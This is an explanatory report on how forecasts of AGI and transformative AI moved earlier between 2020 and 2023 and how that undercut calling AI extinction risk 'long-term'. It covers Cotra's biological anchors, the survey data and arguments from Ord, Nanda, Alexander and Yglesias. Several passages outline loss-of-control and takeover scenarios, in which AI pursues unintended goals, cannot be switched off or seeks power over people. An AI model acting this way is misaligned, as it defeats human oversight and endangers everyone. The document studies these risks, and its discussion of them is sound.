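# How shorter AGI forecasts undercut the "long-term" label for catastrophic AI risk, 2020–2023

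## How AI risk came to be called long-term

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill most or all people, or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Until about 2020, the researchers and funders who worried about this usually called it a "long-term" risk to distinguish it from the harms existing AI systems were already causing. Over the next three years, many forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI moved earlier, and a number of safety advocates began to describe extinction as a danger to people now alive. Some of their allies objected that "long-term" referred to a moral view and had little to do with timing. Critics of the field said the forecasts were speculation and the advocates had only changed their vocabulary.

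### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a human can, though forecasters disagree about how capable it must be to qualify. Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about "high-level" or "human-level machine intelligence" instead, with varying definitions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked about machines that together beat the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A stricter definition should produce a later date, all else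 equal, so these forecasts mean little without their definitions.

Transformative AI is a looser idea, defined by AI's effect on the world and leaving open how closely the AI resembles a human mind. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016 would very likely qualify. So would AI that could replace human scientists in developing a world-changing technology, or an AI-based surveillance or weapons system powerful enough to cause such a transition by itself. A system might do one of these things while lacking many ordinary human abilities, so transformative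 AI could arrive before AGI.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. It is usually a spread of probabilities over years, and its median is the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that it will have arrived.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny would count as such a loss. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of disaster on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord illustrated the difference with asteroids in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Astronomers treat asteroids more than ten kilometres across as extinction threats. Those between one and ten kilometres could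 cause a severe global catastrophe, though perhaps only the largest could permanently damage humanity's prospects. Ord, unusually, dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before the deaths.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start both, distinguished two versions of longtermism in a reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Longtermism is the view that people today should treat protecting future generations as *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. MacAskill wrote that his definition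 in early 2020 was close to the strong version, but that he now preferred to promote the weaker one because he was more confident of it.

### Two camps

In February 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, described in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* how people in AI ethics and policy used the terms "near-term" and "long-term". In this usage, near-term issues were those that society already faced or would soon face, such as data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving car crashes and autonomous weapons. They were concrete and fairly well understood, and they came from narrow systems already in use, for example in medical diagnosis and predictive policing. Worries about jobs were also near-term. Grace and colleagues opened their survey report with the prospect that self-driving vehicles would replace millions of drivers within a decade.

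"Long-term" issues centred on AGI and on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The central fear was loss of control, in which people build a system more capable than themselves, find that it is pursuing goals they did not intend, and cannot correct it or switch it off. The word and the technology were so closely linked that a 2016 White House report referred to "long-term concerns of AGI" as if the two naturally went together. Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that usage was already widening to include long-lasting effects, such as changes in the balance of power between states.

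"Near-term" and "long-term" had also become labels for two groups of people. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and argued that the separation was a mistake, since present policies and research habits could shape what happened later. Relations between the two sides were poor. Presentists called the futurists' fears overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some futurists held that their problem was far more important than any the presentists worked on. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, described the divide as often "a sore and contentious point of discussion". In the best-known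 put-down, Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

### Why the label seemed apt

Ng thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Most researchers who answered surveys expected human-level AI sooner than that, but still decades off. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, in 2012 and 2013, typically gave even odds of it by 2040 to 2050. The 352 researchers who replied to Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave even odds, in aggregate, within 45 years, and Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2060 from a new sample in late 2019. These estimates are not very reliable. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which is logically much the same question, the answer was 122 years. Karnofsky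 suspected that survey respondents mostly answered without much thought. Still, anyone who said in 2019 that AGI would arrive around mid-century or later was giving a fair account of the field's surveyed opinion.

But the aggregate forecast that gave even odds of arrival within 45 years also gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine, by 2025. Karnofsky himself put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He added that Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, would probably have worked on AI risk without this belief, but that the belief was important to how highly it ranked the cause.

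The label came partly from distance in time and partly from a moral argument that the advocates themselves made. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger to a wide readership, had argued since the early 2000s that extinction is uniquely bad because of everything it prevents. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and nearly everyone who will ever live has not yet been born. Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, had made the point in 1984 by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. Survivors of the first war might rebuild over the centuries, but the second would also prevent every later life. Someone who gives those lives the same weight as present ones will think going from 99% killed to 100% is far worse than going from peace to 99%, and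 will accept that even a small reduction in the probability of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people alive today. Bostrom drew this conclusion for standard utilitarians, though he is not one himself.

Ord argued similarly. His talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity* (2019) starts from the idea that the species could survive for billions of years, and he told Wiblin and Koehler that he wrote *The Precipice* (2020) out of hope for what humanity might achieve if it got through the present period. But he thought his colleagues had been making the case badly. He said they talked about a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of catastrophe and an expected 10<sup>15</sup> lives saved, when they could have appealed to the traditions and hopes that everyone would lose.

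An argument of this kind can hold even if superintelligence is far off. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a 2016 exchange in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited survey data to show that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who took the risk seriously, answered that Bostrom had never assumed superintelligence was imminent.

Funders then built the vocabulary into their budgets. In 2018 Open Philanthropy described a plan under which it might divide its capital into buckets, with one aiming to do the most good according to a "long-termist" worldview and another according to a "near-termist" one. Work on existential risk, including risk from AI, fell under the longtermist bucket. In the podcast episode *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Open Philanthropy's Berger explained that staff had first called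 the other category "short-termism", found that it sounded like a slur, changed it to "neartermism", and eventually settled on "global health and wellbeing". The Long-Term Future Fund also made grants for AI safety. By 2020, a researcher working on loss of control could easily be paid from a budget with "long-term" in its name, regardless of when they expected AGI to arrive.

### Ord's estimate

*The Precipice* contains the most widely cited estimate of AI risk from this period. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at about 10% over the next hundred years. He explained the figure to Wiblin and Koehler as the product of two judgements. There is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and, if they do, an 80% chance that humanity comes through still in charge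 of its future:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

He rated every other risk in his table much lower, with engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He put the total for all existential risks at 1 in 6. These figures reflect his assumption that people will recognize the dangers and respond; if the world mostly kept ignoring them, he thought the total would be nearer 1 in 3.

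Ord presented these numbers as subjective guesses, accurate to an order of magnitude, and said that readers need not accept them. Surveyed researchers were more optimistic than Ord about the outcome of advanced AI. He gave a 20% chance of losing control once superhuman AI exists, while the median respondent gave a 5% chance in 2016 and 2% in 2019 to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. On timing, Ord was close to the surveys. He did not think that the risks from AI or engineered pandemics would, or even could, materialise the next year, but he thought that they might well do so within the century.

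### Two uses of one word

People who call AI risk "long-term" may mean that the harm is far off, or that the harm, whenever it comes, matters largely because of its effects on the far future. Around 2020, many people used the term in both senses at once.

### Groups and events

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, works closely with the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Now called Coefficient Giving, it reports having directed more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The Center for AI Safety, led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, is a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. The AI ethics researchers around Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical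 AI team until December 2020, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, study the harms of systems already in use and regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms.

The main events begin with the release of a language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next, and end with an international summit. Ord recounts many of the later events in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

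- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3, a large language model.
- **March 2021:** Bender, Gebru and two co-authors publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models.
- **August 2022:** MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, a book-length case for longtermism.
- **November 2022:** FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading donor to effective altruism, files for bankruptcy. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
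- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, voice deep concern about AI. Both sign the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
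- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on the safety of advanced AI.
- **November 2023:** Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain.

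## How forecasts of human-level AI moved closer, 2020–2023

Between 2020 and the summer of 2022, a small group of people who studied the cost of training large models shortened their forecasts of human-level AI. AI researchers as a whole, including two of the founders of deep learning, hardly changed theirs until after ChatGPT was released.

### What GPT-3 showed about scale

A language model's average error in predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, is its "loss". Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes to find out what made the loss fall. They found that it fell steadily with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more training data and more computation, while the shape of the model made little difference. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L depended on the computation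 C through a simple power law:

L ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten eventually.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) extended the test to much larger models. They trained eight, the largest of which, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They then gave each model tasks it had not been specifically trained for, described in plain text with between zero and a few dozen worked examples. Earlier language models had typically needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do a new task from the prompt alone. It could unscramble words, do three-digit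 arithmetic and use a newly invented word in a sentence. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64% with no examples and 71% with several, which equalled or beat models tuned for the quiz under the same conditions. It still struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and with some reading-comprehension tests.

Across 42 benchmarks, the average accuracy of GPT-3 models rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had a similar design but less than a hundredth of the parameters, and according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) it mostly lacked the ability to learn tasks from a prompt. Researchers at a workshop on GPT-3, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model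 and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

Scaling laws mattered to forecasters because they turned part of a scientific question into an economic one. If a known training method keeps producing better models as developers spend more on it, forecasters can ask how much computation human-level AI would take and when someone will be able to pay for it. But the laws only predict how accurately a model will predict text, not how accurate it must be to do a scientist's job, so forecasters have to estimate that threshold another way.

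### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her AI forecast on the human brain. She did most of the work on her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, between May 2019 and July 2020, and posted a draft in September 2020. She later explained the method at length in an interview with Daniel Filan.

Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She imagined a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it throughout the economy, and she forecast the year in which someone could afford the computation to train it.

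Earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil had also based their forecasts on the brain. They expected AGI between 2010 and 2030, when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this was too early, because a powerful enough computer still needs the right program. In machine learning, finding that program means training a model, which takes far more computation than running it afterward.

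Cotra's estimate starts with the brain's computation. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to between one and ten operations. Sceptics suspect that neurons also do a lot of computation internally. But there is only about one neuron for every thousand synapses, so each neuron would have to do a great deal of extra computation to change the total much. Cotra still allowed for an error of a couple of orders of magnitude.

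She then adjusted for the difference between brains and software. A transformative model could have a somewhat narrower range of abilities than a person, which lowers the computation required, but human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, just as cameras are less efficient than eyes. She guessed that a model built with 2020 techniques would need to be about ten times larger than the brain, and so use around 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

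Next comes the cost of training a model of that size. Kaplan and colleagues' results gave her a rough rule for how many data points a model needs, given its number of parameters. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a data point. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a model learning the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it won. A model learning to do research might have to work for much longer. Cotra called this interval the "effective horizon length", and it enters the calculation directly:

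training computation ≈ operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Her central figures for short-horizon training are close to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, a horizon of 32 seconds and 22 trillion data points. Multiplying these gives about 10<sup>31</sup> operations, some 30 million times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. With long horizons, the total rises to about 10<sup>38</sup>.

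Short, medium and long horizons gave her three of her six "anchors". The other three approach the cost of training differently:

- The lifetime anchor assumes that AI could learn as efficiently as a child. It adds up the brain's computation over about 30 years of life and arrives at only 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection, and counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons.
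- The genome anchor lies between these. It imagines a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but one that developers can train about as efficiently as they train ordinary models.

The resulting range spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and Cotra had to decide how much weight to give each part. She gave less weight to the lifetime anchor because existing models had always needed far more experience than people to learn a task. She also gave less weight to any estimate implying that transformative AI was already cheap, since somebody would probably have built it if a million dollars were enough. Most of the criticism she received was about these weights. She found that equal weights changed the median little but greatly changed the probability of arrival within five or ten years. She trusted the median most, though Open Philanthropy cared more about the chance of an early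 arrival.

The last step converts the estimated computation requirement into a date. Cotra projected that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, with slower improvement later in the century. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the amount of computation needed, but called this the least understood of her three projections. An OpenAI study had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result in image recognition was halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no model can yet do. Her third projection was spending. She supposed that a developer with a good chance of building something extraordinary might pay $1 billion for a training run in 2020, rising to 1% of a large economy's output by about 2050. Starting at $100 billion instead would raise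 her estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%.

In 2020, Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050.

Filan suggested to her that so many uncertain inputs might give false precision. She answered that the usual alternative, judging how impressive AI has become and extrapolating, leaves even more room for disagreement. Someone who thinks AI has automated 0.1% of jobs may conclude that AGI is a thousand years away, while someone who thinks vision and language are solved may expect it in two years. Her method at least replaced that argument with quantities people could try to measure.

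The dates also affected the work of Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy. If it had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, Cotra said, it would have favoured slower and broader work, such as reaching high-school students, and talked much less about AI. A real chance that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years justified supporting particular research on the kinds of system developers were already building.

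### Cotra's revision in August 2022

Two years after finishing most of the report, and some months before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra published new figures.

| | 2020 forecast | August 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 15% chance of arrival | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Cotra's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 more than doubled, while her estimate for 2050 rose by only ten points. When a reader noted how steeply the yearly probability fell after 2040, Cotra explained that spending on large training runs was growing very fast from a low base. She expected that if this boom did not produce transformative AI, spending growth would slow and the yearly chance of developing it would fall.

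Her most important reason for the change was that she had lowered her estimate of how capable a model would need to be. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it could speed up the development of more general systems. For example, if AI researchers would otherwise need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI tools that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

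This lower bar also affected the horizon length. Cotra had thought that transformative AI would need to learn difficult new skills quickly, an ability that developers would have to train over long horizons. She had since seen little evidence that such training took less compute than she had supposed, but she had become less convinced that the first transformative systems would need it, since programming comes with plentiful data and quick feedback. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a scaled-up language model would be enough.

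Her other reasons were corrections to her earlier forecast and events since then. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had also treated investment in research as a simple trend, although profitable AI products would attract more money and AI tools might do some of the research. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling, and progress on some benchmarks had been much faster than forecasters predicted. She updated only modestly on the lack of a stall, because she had already expected deep learning to keep improving.

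Much of the shift in Cotra's forecast came from reconsidering what transformative AI requires. Someone who rejected the argument about automating AI research could accept everything she had observed since 2020 and still keep a forecast close to her old one.

She also listed considerations on the other side, which she thought much weaker. Companies had done less with language models commercially than she had expected, which might mean that the models were less capable than they looked or that useful products were harder to build. A 2022 result from DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, had shown that developers should increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, while her report had assumed that data could grow more slowly. For a model of fixed, brain-like size, this meant more data and a higher cost, and so a later date. Some readers found that conclusion strange, since a more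 efficient way to train models should bring AI closer. The result pushes the date back only if the forecaster has already set the model's size by comparison with the brain.

Cotra also acknowledged that social pressure could have biased her revision. A large change would make her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a reason to revise her forecast too little. She might also have revised it too much, because most of her friends believed in short timelines, she had constantly heard that hers were too long, and she spent far more time imagining fast scenarios than slow ones. She called the new numbers volatile.

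### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had two questions on AGI, each with detailed criteria for its arrival. The question on "weakly general" AI required a single system to pass a conversational Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college-entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* without excessive practice. The stricter question required a system to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, score highly across a broad range of academic subjects, solve interview-level programming problems and physically assemble a complicated model car.

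The median forecast on the stricter question was around mid-century or later soon after it opened in 2020, and had fallen to the early 2030s by the end of 2023. By then the median for weakly general AI was in the second half of the 2020s. Neither question requires AI to have transformed the economy, so people answering them should give earlier dates than a forecaster using Cotra's definition, even if they all expect the same rate of progress.

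### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT influenced forecasters partly by showing them what language models could already do. Matthew Barnett had been known for expecting AGI late, and earlier in 2022 he had offered to bet against people with short timelines. In his December 2022 post *Updating my AI timelines*, he moved his median for transformative AI to about 2047. He defined transformative AI as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, or something of comparable significance. He had expected language models to have great trouble with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the answer, but using ChatGPT helped persuade him that this barrier was weaker than he had thought. He had tried earlier versions of GPT-3 without finding good prompts, and he attributed his change of mind more to his own previous ignorance than to any major new ability in the model.

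Barnett gave other reasons, including larger training budgets and shorter expected delays from regulation. He also cited almost everyone else's shift towards shorter timelines, after trying to allow for a bandwagon effect. Together with Cotra's remarks about her friends, this is a reason not to count each revision as a separate piece of evidence, because the forecasters were reading one another.

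In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio described how his mind changed during the winter and spring of 2023. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of superhuman AI and had followed the argument, but he thought it would become relevant only in the distant future, since human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language and apparent reasoning. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing.

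He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this by using more computation and more or better data, without changing anything fundamental. He had also spent over two years on his own approach to the missing reasoning ability, so he could see how the remaining gap might close. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. "Our horizon for risk just got much shorter," he told The New Yorker Radio Hour, explaining that he and most of his colleagues had expected systems as competent as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50.

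Counted from 2023, Bengio's range runs from 2028 to 2043. Cotra's revised forecast, which many people already considered short, gave only slightly better than even odds of transformative AI by 2043. The two forecasts had different targets, but Bengio still claimed much more confidence than Cotra. He also relied on personal judgement, whereas she used a model whose assumptions others could inspect.

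Geoffrey Hinton's new range was similar. In March 2023, he told CBS that he had until recently expected "general purpose A.I." in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less (Prakash 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). When he left Google that spring, he told the New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and that he obviously no longer thought so (Popular Science, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gave his new, tentative estimate as 5 to 20 years. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred years.

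Hinton changed his mind mainly because he came to think that digital systems might be better at learning than the brain. He had long assumed that artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of it. But many identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once. He told the BBC, in comments reported by Fortune (2023), that it was as if whenever one person in a group of 10,000 learned something, all the others knew it too. This argument bears on how capable AI could eventually become, as well as on when. It also partly predates ChatGPT. According to The San Juan Daily Star's account of his New York Times interview, he began to change his mind in 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems with much more data.

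Hinton still used long-term language after he shortened his forecast. In a later interview for the University of Edinburgh, he recalled wanting people to understand that there was a real existential threat, "even though it's longer term".

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The best evidence of whether the field as a whole changed its mind, and not just two well-known scientists, comes from AI Impacts, the group behind the 2016 survey. It asked researchers very similar questions in 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses to the later survey from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about four times as many respondents as in 2022. For each person who answered a timing question, the team fitted a curve of probability over time, and then averaged the curves.

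| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | not comparable here | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast from the question about tasks, which 1,714 people answered in 2023, moved only one year closer between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3. It then moved 13 years closer in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues drew the 2023 sample from six venues instead of two, but found no sign that this had much effect on the answers. The year given for a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

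The size of the shift is hard to interpret. Respondents who named the year in which they expected the chance to reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Even the longer figure was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, so forecasts do seem to have moved closer. But for the 32 specific tasks that had also appeared in the 2022 survey, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. The 774 people who answered the question about occupations still expected full automation nearly seventy years later than the other group expected machines to outperform people at every task. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

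The researchers' view of the danger changed much less than their view of the date. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in both years, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

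## The view that extinction risk is a near-term danger

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, a date that most people then alive could expect to see. During 2022, several writers drew a practical conclusion from forecasts like hers. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, then the ordinary wish to stay alive is reason enough to prevent it, and nobody has to care about the distant future first. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

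1. Transformative AI may well arrive within the lifetime of people now alive.
2. If it arrives, there is a non-trivial chance that it will kill them.
3. Almost any moral view treats such a danger as urgent.
4. So the case for reducing the risk needs no premise about distant generations.

The first two premises are factual claims, and defenders of the argument expect most disagreement to be about them. They want the third premise to be modest enough for a listener to accept without any philosophy.

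### The factual premises

In his April 2022 essay *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander cites Cotra's estimates of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He adds that some people, such as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected it sooner. In what he calls a deliberately inflammatory restatement of the danger, he writes that for anyone under about 50, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The age limit fits the 2052 date, when someone who was 50 in 2022 would be 80.

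In this first version, "near-term" meant "within your lifetime". People in AI ethics would not have called an event with a median date 30 years away near-term, but Alexander was comparing 2052 with a much more distant future. Effective altruists often introduced AI risk by asking whether people living in the year 30,000 matter as much as people living now.

Alexander did not say how large a chance of death would be enough. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had proposed a figure two months earlier. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, whose title abbreviates "effective altruism" and "existential risk", Nanda (2022) argued that two claims would support most of the movement's practical conclusions: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance of doing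 so. He believed both, and thought most pitches to newcomers depended on at least one of them.

Nanda's case for the 1% starts with the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence through a crude search, even though brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through a birth canal. Engineers face neither constraint, so he saw no reason for machines to stop at the human level. A species that shares the world with something much smarter may end up like gorillas, which survive mainly because humans want them to. Developers also find it hard to specify what an AI system should aim for. A system with the wrong aim might have reason to compete with people for power, especially if it has three properties that Nanda took from a report by Joe Carlsmith: superhuman skill at some important tasks, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of how gaining power over people would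 help it.

He thought there was a good chance that language models would reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger, and he treated forecasts like Cotra's as an upper bound on the timeline. If deep learning turned out to be a fad, he thought there was still time for another approach, because AI research was less than 70 years old and he reckoned that a paradigm lasts 10 to 30 years.

Nanda called it "by no means obvious" that this chain of reasoning holds. He estimated the chance of extinction at 10–20%, with high uncertainty, and offered 1% as a figure a more sceptical person could accept.

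A sceptic might indeed get there without trusting anyone in AI safety. If human-level AI has an even chance of arriving in someone's lifetime, a 2% chance that it then causes extinction gives

0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

Zhang and colleagues' respondents in 2019 came close to these figures, with a median date of 2060 and a median 2% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The match is rough because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, such an outcome might come long after 2060, and multiplying two medians does not give any particular respondent's belief. But it suggests that Nanda's threshold was within the ordinary range of opinion among AI researchers even before forecasts shortened.

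His argument about biology is briefer, and he said he had thought about it much less. COVID-19 had killed about 15 million people by his count, and a virus that spread as well but was as lethal as smallpox would kill around 30% of those infected. Some laboratories were already trying to make dangerous viruses more transmissible. He thought it plausible that somebody would eventually make and release a pathogen far worse than any natural one, but he found it easier to see how AI could kill literally everyone than how a pathogen could.

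### A modest moral premise

Nanda accepted the conclusion without the usual philosophical premises. He described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. He had some sympathy for person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so failing to create happy future people wrongs no one. He also gave people alive today significantly more weight than distant generations, but said that none of these views made an important difference to what he should do.

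The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar position from outside the field in August 2022, after reading MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, he wrote that the people worried about AI were claiming a significant chance of human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He considered that claim very controversial, but thought it became no more so by adding that people should try hard to prevent the extinction. He imagined a charity worker studying bed nets who discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifespan of people alive today. The worker would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but it would be strange to start by converting them to the general philosophy of giving that had led to the study of bed nets.

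Yglesias chose an easy case, because his parasite is *very likely* to kill everyone, but he thought the AI case was similar. By then, Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040, and she believed that existing research programmes would probably lead to an AI takeover without specific countermeasures. A disaster expected "before your new roof needs to be replaced" should worry a selfish person as much as an altruist. But many people who take AI risk seriously put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. For them, the third premise has to hold even when the probability of a very large loss is small.

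Nanda replied that people expect bridges and aeroplanes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand, even if they have never studied decision theory. He conceded that someone could reasonably refuse to spend a large share of their resources on preventing a disaster that will probably never happen. He also conceded that anyone who rejected his probabilities might need strong longtermism after all, because if the chance of extinction is small enough, only the enormous number of possible future people could make the expected loss large.

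Extinction also requires killing everyone, not just almost everyone. The dead would have to include Australian farmers, submarine crews and people in bunkers, which Nanda called a really high bar. Parfit's argument makes the last 1% of deaths the most important part of the catastrophe. Someone who counts only people now alive has no such reason to single out extinction, and Nanda was content to work against the collapse of civilisation as well. "Existential risk" is therefore not quite the right name for what this argument is about, because the term includes a loss of human potential in which nobody dies early, and fear for one's own life gives no direct reason to prevent that.

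Alexander looked for cases in which a longtermist and a "thoughtful short-termist" would do different things. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, because the gain compounds over centuries, or might try to improve a civilisation's values gradually. He also constructed a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equal for someone who counts only the living:

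1 billion × 0.1 = 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million deaths' worth of harm

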